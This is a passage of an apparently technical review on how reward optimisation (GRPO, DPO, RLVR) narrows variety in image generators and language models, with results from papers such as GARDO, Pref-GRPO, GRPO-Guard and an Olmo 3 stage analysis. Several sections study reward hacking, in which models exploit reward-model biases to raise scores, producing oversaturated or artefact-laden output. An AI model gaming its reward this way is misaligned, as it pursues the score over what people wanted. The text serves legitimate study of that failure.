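| The same, with a KL penalty on every picture (β = 0.01) | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
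| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The first three columns come from training on legibility for 600 steps, and the last three from training on GenEval for 2,000. GRPO without a penalty cut variety by 17% and 29%, and the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. When Liu and colleagues trained the same generator on GenEval, its pictures seemed to lose quality. These figures suggest that they lost variety as well.

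Neither reward was learned from human preferences, so annotators' tastes can't explain the damage. A legibility score is biased in a broader sense, because it overrates an ugly picture with clear lettering, but it doesn't favour ugliness. A picture with the right words gets full marks whatever its background, and the exact solution would keep all such pictures in the reference model's proportions. Unless the noise and blur also made the words easier to read, they probably came from the way training reached the high scores.

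Without the diversity bonus, GARDO recovered about half of the lost variety in the legibility run and 70% in the GenEval run, at nearly the same reward. This fits the explanation that a few untrustworthy scores cause much of the loss. However, having some penalty may matter more than choosing which pictures to penalise, and a run that penalised a random 10% of pictures would help test this. Adding the bonus restored nearly all the variety in the legibility run and raised it above the untuned model's in the GenEval run.

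The training algorithm can make a large difference to variety even when the reward and the score reached are the same. He and colleagues repeated the GenEval experiment with DiffusionNFT, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't calculate the probabilities of denoising steps. Without a penalty, variety fell to 11.78. With GARDO, the HPSv3 quality score rose to 12.17, well above the untuned model's 9.70, but variety was still only 14.57. GARDO had reached the same GenEval score with GRPO and kept a variety of 24.95.

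They also built a toy example in which the reward is known exactly. A small diffusion model learned to produce points from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and several regions had a high reward. Training barely raised the reward when the KL penalty was strong, and the model collapsed onto part of the high-reward area when it was weak. With the diversity bonus, the model found all the high-reward clusters, including one that the original model had produced only a tenth as often as the others. No reward model was involved, so reward-model bias can't have caused this collapse.

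### Small gaps between scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards as a cause. It observes that reward models give very similar scores to pictures made from the same prompt, so the division inflates negligible gaps into what it calls illusory advantages. Training then steers the generator towards differences that are meaningless or that reflect the reward model's biases.

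Their method replaces scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They trained FLUX this way and compared it with Flow-GRPO runs on ordinary scores. When the score came from HPSv2, the pictures became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. When it came from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to score pictures, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The win-rate version showed neither problem. It also scored 69.5 on the researchers' own test of how well pictures follow prompts, compared with 61.3 for untuned FLUX, 58.8 after training on HPSv2 and 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward.

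This comparison changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it. To separate the two, Wang, Li and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. The drift towards dark pictures largely disappeared, which they take as evidence that training is stabilised mainly by comparing pictures rather than maximising a score. But the prompt-following score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The remaining five points of the gain came with the switch to the pairwise model, so most of the gain may be due to better judgements.

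Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so they can't work quite as the explanation suggests. If a model ranks eight pictures in a consistent order, the best gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53, however similar the pictures are, so tiny gaps still produce full-sized updates. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. A picture that scores far above seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.65 from raw scores and 1.53 from win rates. That could slow the drift towards an extreme style without removing the bias towards it.

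He et al. tested the division more directly by leaving it out. This recovered a third of the lost variety in the legibility run but only 5% in the GenEval run. Both runs used rule-based rewards, and the effect may be larger for learned reward models, whose scores lie closer together.

In another *Pref-GRPO* experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise judgements at random during training. The prompt-following score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, and PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.90. This moderate random error did little harm, whereas the consistent biases of HPSv2 and UnifiedReward visibly changed the pictures.

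The researchers did not measure variety in any of these runs. The closest evidence is a score for how well a model produces the style a prompt requests, which fell from 83.9 to 75.2 after training on HPSv2 and rose to 88.4 with Pref-GRPO. The quality scores from PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor are less informative, because all three rose slightly even in the HPSv2 run, whose pictures the researchers judged severely oversaturated.

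### Faults in the updates

*GRPO-Guard* attributes over-optimisation in image generators to a failure of clipping, a safety mechanism in GRPO. GRPO divides the probability of each denoising step under the updated model by its probability when the model made the picture. Clipping stops the update once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1 in the direction the update is pushing it. This should limit how strongly training reinforces high-scoring pictures and suppresses low-scoring ones.

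In a flow model, each step adds normally distributed noise, and Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, show that the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log \text{ratio} = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2\,dt} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{dt}}$$

Here Δμ is how far training has moved the centre of the step, σ is the noise strength, dt is the length of the step and ε is the random noise. The noise term averages zero, but the squared term is never positive, so the ratios tend to fall below 1. They rarely reach the upper limit, the limit that restrains reinforcement. In the Flow-GRPO runs that Wang, Liang and colleagues examined, clipping never stopped an update at the upper limit but stopped many at the lower limit, nearly all in the last denoising step.

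Their correction cancels the squared term and rescales the rest, which makes the ratios symmetrical. It also evens out the size of the updates, which had varied about twentyfold across denoising steps. The reward doesn't change. In the table, quality is the average of three reward models' scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), with the untuned generator set to 1.

| Generator and method | Reward | Reward reached, standard | Reward reached, corrected | Quality, standard | Quality, corrected |
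|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | Legibility | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, DanceGRPO | Legibility | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

At nearly equal rewards, the correction restored almost all the lost quality in both legibility runs, which supports the inference that most of that damage came from the training process. In the GenEval run on Stable Diffusion, the correction restored only about a third of the lost quality. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of pictures and also preferred the corrected models.

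The PickScore runs are the most relevant to variety. With standard clipping, different random starts gave nearly identical faces, and bodies became distorted. With the correction, the faces stayed varied at a slightly higher PickScore. Both runs used the same reward model, with the same biases, so the collapse was not necessary to reach that score. The quality measure rose by 16% as the faces converged, perhaps because its three reward models favour some of the same features as PickScore.

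This evidence has two weaknesses. Wang, Liang and colleagues judged variety by looking at sample pictures, without a numerical measure. They also used a lower learning rate for the corrected runs, so these may have moved less far from the original generator. They accept that their method can't remove reward hacking caused by the reward model itself. PickScore's bias towards attractive faces could still have determined what the images collapsed towards, while faulty clipping let the collapse go too far.

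The idea that the training method is at fault is older. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed two causes, which they called inductive and primacy biases. Both are biases of the training method and are unrelated to which images the reward model scores highly.

The first cause is that training ignores the order of the denoising steps. Earlier methods, such as the one Black and colleagues used, gave every step the same reward, based on the finished picture. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small network, called a critic, to predict the finished picture's score from each partly denoised picture. Each step's reward was the actual score minus this prediction, and they updated the generator after every step.

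The second cause is overfitting to early experience. Zhang and colleagues found that inactive neurons in their critic seemed to restrain over-optimisation and active ones to encourage it, so they periodically reset the active ones. Earlier research had suggested that inactive neurons harm a network's ability to learn, and that resetting them helps. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method gave a better trade-off between learning speed and performance on rewards that the generator had not trained on. Those scores can't rule out reward-model bias, because the other reward models may have the same bias. Zhang and colleagues also reported more varied pictures at high rewards, but they based this on examples.

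### The visual habits of different rewards

The *Pref-GRPO* runs differed only in their reward model, so their oversaturated and dark pictures fit the prediction that different reward models cause different collapses. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, tuning Janus-Pro, a generator with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on several rewards for about 3,000 steps each.

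| Reward | What it scores | Visual habits after training |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| GDino | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes with the objects in the centre |
| ORM | Whether a vision-language model thinks the picture matches the prompt | Simple scenes with the objects in the centre |
| HPS and GDino | Both | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

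GDino and ORM are built differently but reward much the same thing, and training on them produced the same changes in style. Random errors in two unrelated models would be unlikely to do that, so the direction of change seems to follow from what is rewarded, as the hypothesis predicts. Hong and colleagues say that training on GDino or ORM also reduced diversity, but they did not measure it, so the comparison doesn't show how much was lost with each reward.

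With every reward, the pictures had faults such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues attribute these faults to a blind spot that the reward models share. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without them, and checked which picture each model scored higher. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward, the best of the existing models, did so in 68%. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

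A blind spot explains why training didn't remove the faults, but not why it would create them. The rewards reduced realism only in the larger Janus-Pro, which was the better generator to begin with. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the pictures, its realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS and to 0.517 with GDino. The smaller version became more realistic under every reward, with its score rising from 0.355 to 0.452 with HPS and to 0.410 with GDino.

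Tuning the larger version with HPS and GDino together raised its overall WISE score from 0.469 to 0.516, whereas HPS alone had lowered it to 0.451 and GDino alone had left it unchanged. But the colours stayed oversaturated, because the HPS score was still easier to raise during training.

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to detect the faults. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of the answer "no" as the reward. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher reward in 80% of the pairs, though this figure may overstate its accuracy if the pairs overlap with those 200 pictures.

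Adding the detector to HPS raised the larger version's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the untuned generator's. The smaller version's realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547 as the colours became less vivid. Correcting a known gap in the reward can therefore repair much of the damage to quality. Part of the improvement in colour may simply be because a second reward weakens the pressure to raise the HPS score.

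### Rewards for sets of pictures

All the rewards discussed so far score one picture at a time, so the five-hundredth near-identical portrait gets the same score as the first if it is equally good. Two studies from 2026 instead used rewards based on what a picture adds to a set.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the average and the spread of those features in the two sets. For a single normally distributed feature, it is

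$$\text{FID} = (\mu_{\text{gen}} - \mu_{\text{real}})^2 + (s_{\text{gen}} - s_{\text{real}})^2$$

where μ is the average and s the standard deviation. Suppose that the real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right average but a standard deviation of 0.2 has an FID of 0.64, even if every one of its pictures could pass as real. The distance falls to zero only if the spread is right too.

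FID usually needs about 50,000 pictures, which is far too many for every training step. The researchers therefore keep a set of 5,000 generated pictures, replace 50 of them with new ones, and recalculate FID. All 50 new pictures get the same reward, which is higher when the recalculated FID is lower. Every ten steps, the researchers regenerate the whole set with the current generator.

They tested this on SiT, which makes pictures of a requested category, such as a breed of dog. After 450 training steps, FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77, and a similar distance based on a different recognition network fell from 230 to 165. When they instead trained SiT on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising, FID increased to 34.26, and the pictures lost their variety and developed rainbow patterns.

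The two rewards differ in what they measure, as well as in whether they score sets or single pictures. FID measures closeness to real photographs, while ImageReward predicts human preference. A generator that changed its style under ImageReward would have a worse FID even if its pictures stayed varied. The result therefore doesn't exclude reward-model bias. A fairer control would score single pictures on their resemblance to real photographs.

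Onoda, Parmas and colleagues come closer to a controlled test in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). They first list the kinds of picture they want, such as seven colour schemes, and score each picture on every kind. For a set of k pictures, their method, MultiMaxPO, adds up the best score for each kind. Two red pictures score 1 point because they cover only one colour, while a red and a blue picture score 2.

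If each picture belongs to exactly one kind, and kind d has probability q_d, the expected number of kinds in the set is

$$\sum_d \big[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\big]$$

Making kind d slightly more common raises the sum at the rate k(1 − q_d)^(k−1), which is greatest for the rarest kinds. The sum is therefore highest when all kinds are equally common. When pictures are scored singly (k = 1), the probabilities add up to one however uneven they are, so the reward stays the same and does not favour keeping rare kinds.

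In a simulation with nine kinds, a reward for one preferred kind concentrated the probability on it, as one would expect. MultiMaxPO made all nine about equally common and raised the rarest from 1% to 11%, so the chance of seeing the rarest kind at least once in 16 samples rose from 15% to about 85%.

Onoda and colleagues compared MultiMaxPO with GRPO using the same scores, prompts and number of pictures. They used a fixed rule to compute seven colour scores from the pixels, then multiplied these by PickScore, which discouraged poor pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, colour coverage was 0.236 before training, 0.227 after GRPO on single pictures and 0.370 after MultiMaxPO.

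They then applied it to the apparent race of people in pictures for prompts that name an occupation. The Fairness Score is 1 if five racial categories are equally common across all the pictures and 0 if only one appears. An independent classifier gave these results:

| Generator | No tuning | GRPO on single pictures | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.771 |
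| FLUX | 0.387 | 0.364 | 0.581 |

PickScore and the predicted aesthetic rating rose slightly on Stable Diffusion, so the added variety did not reduce quality by these measures. Variety within a single prompt improved less. All five categories appeared in 19% of 16-picture batches, up from 9%, but sampling the categories evenly would produce all five in 86% of batches.

The scores were the same in both methods, so a difference in reward-model bias can't explain the gap between them. The experiment shows that a set-level objective can add variety. It is weaker evidence that the single-picture objective destroys variety, because GRPO on single pictures changed these measures only slightly. All the runs on faces used a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Onoda and colleagues note that the method needs a list of the wanted kinds in advance and can't create a kind that the generator never produces.

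### False signals, amplifiers and indifference to variety

The proposed causes act on different parts of the exact solution. Split the reward gap between two pictures into the true gap, Δr, and the reward's error, Δe. The log-odds after training are then

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{\Delta r + \Delta e}{\beta}$$

Some causes, including reward-model bias, create a false signal, which enters through Δe. Examples are HPSv2's bias towards saturated colour, UnifiedReward's bias towards dark pictures, unreliable scores on unfamiliar pictures, and faults that a reward does not penalise.

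Other causes amplify the training signal. A weak KL penalty, meaning a small β, does this directly. Dividing by a small standard deviation and faulty clipping have a similar effect during training, although real updates don't follow the formula exactly. The two causes proposed by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also fit best in this group, because they concern how training uses a score and not what the score favours. Causes of this kind enlarge true differences as well as false ones, so they can narrow a generator's output even when Δe is zero.

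The last cause is that the formula's reward term does not depend on how many similar pictures the generator already makes. GARDO's diversity bonus and the two set-level rewards add this dependence, so they can increase variety without correcting any score.

D²-Align aims to remove a false signal from the reward, but if its learned vector mainly keeps FLUX close to its original look, it may instead work by limiting how strongly training amplifies all reward differences. Halving a bias and doubling β would reduce the bias's effect equally, but doubling β would also shrink the effect of true differences.

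## Language models: at which training stage variety is lost

After learning to predict text, language models usually go through several more stages of training, only some of which train the model to maximise a reward. If reward-model bias is the main cause of collapse, most of the loss of variety should happen in those reward-based stages. Early evidence fitted this prediction. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

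Later studies disagreed about the stage at which variety is lost. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss to the reward stage in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed it to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras object in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that these studies did not separate the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

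### Following one model through its stages

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the training data and a copy of the model from after each training stage. The researchers compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all built on the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

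Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries, maths and code to stories and contested questions of value. The researchers discarded the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. A neural network turned each answer into an embedding of its meaning, e, and the main measure was the average distance between pairs of answers:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

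K is the number of answers. D is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The table gives the change in D at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

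In both lines, the largest loss came with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward at all.

Supervised fine-tuning increased Instruct's variety, which the Instruct figure doesn't show. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept 38% of the base model's variety, and raised that to 62%. So supervised fine-tuning removed variety with one dataset and restored some with another. DPO then removed nearly all of what the second dataset had restored.

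Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to which models wrote the example answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for the Think line, whereas the Instruct line drew on more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), they replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1, which makes this contrast look weaker. The two datasets also differ in subject matter, and retraining a collapsed model might restore some variety by itself. The comparison therefore shows that the data matter a great deal, but not which property of the data is responsible.

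The difference at the DPO stage is just as hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the Think model had little variety left for DPO to remove. If the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what a model already produces, DPO makes only small changes. But the Instruct line also used different comparisons, including some judged by GPT-4.1, so its larger loss could come from those comparisons.

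During reinforcement learning, variety rose slightly in the Think line and fell slightly in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues again attribute this difference to the starting points. According to *Olmo 3*, however, Instruct also trained on easier maths and code problems than Think and took a larger share of its prompts from general chat.

### Fewer meanings, and fewer mistakes

The other metrics help to identify what disappeared. The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

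$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here the λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by K. If 16 answers form two groups of eight, with identical answers within each group and no similarity between the groups, the score is 2. The average score was about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

A third metric measures variety in wording by counting distinct short sequences of words, adjusted for length. On story prompts, the Think line's score on this metric rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would conclude that training made the stories more varied.

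A fourth metric uses a network that classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another. It gives 0 when the answers imply one another, 1 when they are neutral, and more than 1 when they tend to conflict. On contested questions, the Instruct model fell below 1. The Think model stayed above 1 even though D had fallen by 78%, so its answers still tended to conflict despite their similar language. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those answers reflected several points of view or were just inconsistent.

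Losing some of the variety was desirable, because D also falls when a model stops giving many different wrong answers. The researchers therefore calculated D both for all answers and for correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers. If D fell from 0.20 to 0.10 over all answers and from 0.16 to 0.10 over the correct ones, 60% of the drop would be narrowing among correct answers, and the rest would come from the removal of errors.

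By this measure, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the drop on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on maths, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another. These shares are approximate because the second calculation only includes problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's average may cover easier problems than the tuned models' averages.

The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. On grade-school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already 93% accurate and partly because its answers were nearly identical. Stories have no correct answer, so the split does not apply to them. A language-model judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although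 D had fallen by 63%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing, by inserting an empty block of reasoning so that the Think models skipped it. On summaries of online posts, D rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. These results contradict their conclusion that skipping the reasoning recovered no variety on any task. The summaries got much worse on at least one of the news sets, though, so part of the regained variety probably consists of poor summaries. On most other tasks D hardly changed or fell, which supports the view that training had narrowed the answers themselves.

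### One-sided data at any stage

The Olmo 3 comparison could not vary the data while holding everything else fixed, but Dierking and colleagues did so in their experiment on cultural values. They use the term "default collapse" for the models' shift towards the trained side when a prompt specifies no point of view. The term does not cover failure to adopt another view on request.

Dierking and colleagues trained each model towards each side of six cultural dimensions. The collapse was about as strong on work and family, which they had kept out of training, as on the other subjects. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from preferences all produced it, so they do not attribute it to a particular stage. They attribute it to strong training pressure from a one-sided signal.

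The stages should differ, however, when the data are mixed. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y) over the example answers, and this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 80% of the examples take side A, a perfectly fine-tuned model takes side A 80% of the time. Optimising a reward fitted to an 80–20 split in people's preferences can instead push side A above 99.99%, as the calculation by Slocum and colleagues showed. Preference training can therefore make a model's answers narrower than the data it learned from. The standard runs by Dierking and colleagues cannot show this difference because every example favoured the same side.

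### Collapse under verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no learned reward model, so it offers a cleaner test of the reward model's role. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, on about 7,500 problems. The model went through the problems 20 times, making eight attempts at each problem per pass, with no KL penalty.

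They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts has a Pass@1 of 1% but a Pass@256 of 92%. If the model stops producing that solution after training, Pass@1 barely changes but Pass@256 drops sharply. The table shows average results on two difficult benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

| Passes through the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
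|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five passes raised Pass@1 by almost 11 points and lowered Pass@256 by 4.5. The next fifteen lowered Pass@256 by about another 4.5 points and raised Pass@1 by only 0.4. Meanwhile, success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated Pass@256 for that problem is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can't raise the estimate, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model happens to sample. The estimate is rough, since a model with a 1% success rate will sometimes succeed in one of eight attempts, but they also tested the idea directly. When they updated the model only on problems with no successful attempt, Pass@256 rose above the untuned model's on both difficult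 benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could lower Pass@256, and the declines tended to grow with the success rate.

With a method that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping after five passes instead of 20 also raised Pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, but Pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 36.0%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that the check rewards a model for presenting its answer in the expected form as well as for reasoning correctly. But a preference for a certain answer format can't easily explain why the model lost solutions to difficult problems late in training.

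Pass@256 measures whether a model can still find any correct answer, and a model with one reliable method for every problem would score 100%. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured variety among correct answers directly. They built ModeBench, a set of puzzles with several solutions each, such as colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, or choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it is, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, the measure is

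$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

This score is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions. It is 0.5 if a model divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions and 0.18 if it divides them 90–10. The score is calculated only from correct answers, so removing wrong answers alone cannot lower it.

In one experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of puzzle reduced variety in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python puzzles, the original model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, that number fell to as few as 22.

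Their explanation is the feedback loop that theory predicts under equal rewards, which favours solutions that are already common. They tested it by storing one example of every correct solution the model had found and training on all the stored examples equally. With the smallest model, this raised the chance of a correct answer in eight attempts by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO, and almost doubled the effective number of solutions. When they replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, less variety survived, most clearly in three of the five kinds of puzzle. Both versions used the same correctness check, so the difference came from how often training replayed each solution.

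Finished commercial models show little variety too. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph-colouring problems correctly, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. These models go through many undisclosed training stages, so the result doesn't show which stage reduced the variety.

### Why the RL-Zero models kept 93%

The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety even though their developers used no KL penalty. The measure may partly explain this result. D, the distance between embeddings, covers wrong answers as well as correct ones, and a network that compares meaning can give two different colourings of a graph almost the same embedding. A model could therefore lose many correct solutions while D barely changed.

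The average also includes tasks that the training did not target, such as news summaries for a model rewarded on maths. This explains only part of the gap, because the model trained on maths still kept 90% of the base model's variety on grade-school maths, 99% on algebra and 91% on geometry.

Optimisation pressure may matter more. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model, so training had changed little on this task. However, *Olmo 3* reports large gains for the maths version on competition problems, using prompts tailored to the RL-Zero models. The prompts in the later study may not have brought out what the models had learned.

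The training problems differed as well. The maths version of RL-Zero trained on 13,300 problems, while d'Aliberti and colleagues used just 384 of each kind and went through them eight times. RL-Zero's developers had also removed the problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that problems with high success rates could do the most damage.

One comparison at equal accuracy still suggests that the earlier stages removed more variety than reinforcement learning did. On algebra problems, the maths version of RL-Zero and the Think model without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate. Karouzos and colleagues report that RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and that taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for the Think model. However, the Think model had learned to reason before answering, so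 answering without reasoning put it at an unnatural disadvantage.

### Bias that arrives through the data

Reward models may still be partly responsible for the large loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning, because another model often writes the example answers. If preference training gave that model a bias, the model fine-tuned on its answers learns the bias too.

In the earlier example, a small undeserved bonus raised a style from 10% of outputs to 94%. A second model that perfectly imitates those outputs will also use the style 94% of the time, although its own training used no reward. If the second model then trains on a reward with the same bonus, the share rises to 99%, even at the gentler setting of β = 0.05. If we measured how much variety was lost at each stage, we would attribute almost all of the second model's narrowing to supervised fine-tuning, although a biased reward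 started it.

Biases from other models could have entered Olmo 3's training at several points. Many of the example answers came from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, which had themselves been post-trained. For DPO, the developers made many pairs by simply labelling an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as better than one from a much smaller model in the same family. Training on such pairs raises the implicit reward for whatever distinguishes the large model's writing, including features that people may not care about. In other pairs, a GPT model chose the better answer, so any bias it had towards familiar or polished text could enter the data.

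The developers found one such bias, toward longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or part of a word). In the pairs made without a judge, the corresponding figure was 564, because larger models write longer answers. The bias can therefore come from a judge or from how developers assemble the pairs. For Instruct's chat data, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. DPO still removed 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, but without a run on unfiltered pairs we can't tell whether the filter preserved any variety.

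Narrow data can have causes other than a biased reward, though. Even without bias, two authors would write in fewer ways than a thousand. The models that wrote the Think data may also have lost variety through verifiable rewards or a weak KL penalty. Olmo 3's developers narrowed the data further by discarding code that failed tests and answers that broke the prompt's instructions.

The changes of +4% and −5% in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning stages are also weak evidence about training on a conventional reward model like those in the audits, because these stages did not use one. Most rewards came from automatic checks. For general chat, which supplied about 20% of the prompts for Think and 29% for Instruct, the developers used Qwen3 32B to score each answer from 0 to 1. Such a judge can have biases of its own, but it is a general language model following instructions, not a network trained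 on people's comparisons to score answers.

The judge may even have limited the damage. *Olmo 3* reports that training only on automatically checked instructions improved instruction-following but lowered the quality of chat answers, which is over-optimisation of a verifiable reward. Adding other kinds of prompt, including chat prompts with answers scored by the judge, kept chat quality high.

The RL-Zero version for general chat comes closest to isolating the judge's effect, since it skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Averaged across the per-task scores that Karouzos and colleagues report, it kept about 87% of the base model's variety, the least of the six versions. On everyday requests, its D was 0.155, less than half the base model's 0.319. But the version trained on code, whose rewards came from running programs, kept 88% overall and scored 0.178 on the same requests. A drop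 of that size therefore doesn't require a learned judge.

Karouzos and colleagues knew of no study that had isolated the effect of the training method from that of the data, and none of the experiments above separates inherited reward bias from other kinds of narrowness in the data. A direct test would start with one model and make three teachers from it: one with no preference training, one trained on a biased reward, and one trained on the same reward with the bias removed, at equal optimisation pressure. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of one base model on equal numbers of each teacher's answers to the same prompts. If only the students of the biased teacher lost much variety, the reward bias would have reached them through the data. If the students of both preference-trained teachers lost equally much, removing the bias would not have helped.

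## Incidents in deployed chatbots

Companies rarely publish the rewards or data behind their chatbots, so outsiders can't run such a test on them. But OpenAI has twice explained how a reward changed ChatGPT's behaviour, and the maker of the code editor Cursor has described similar problems with its coding model.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention creatures so often in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became even more common with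 GPT-5.4.

A second investigation found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. This difference alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the habit. People who chose Nerdy may also have talked about fantasy games more than other users.

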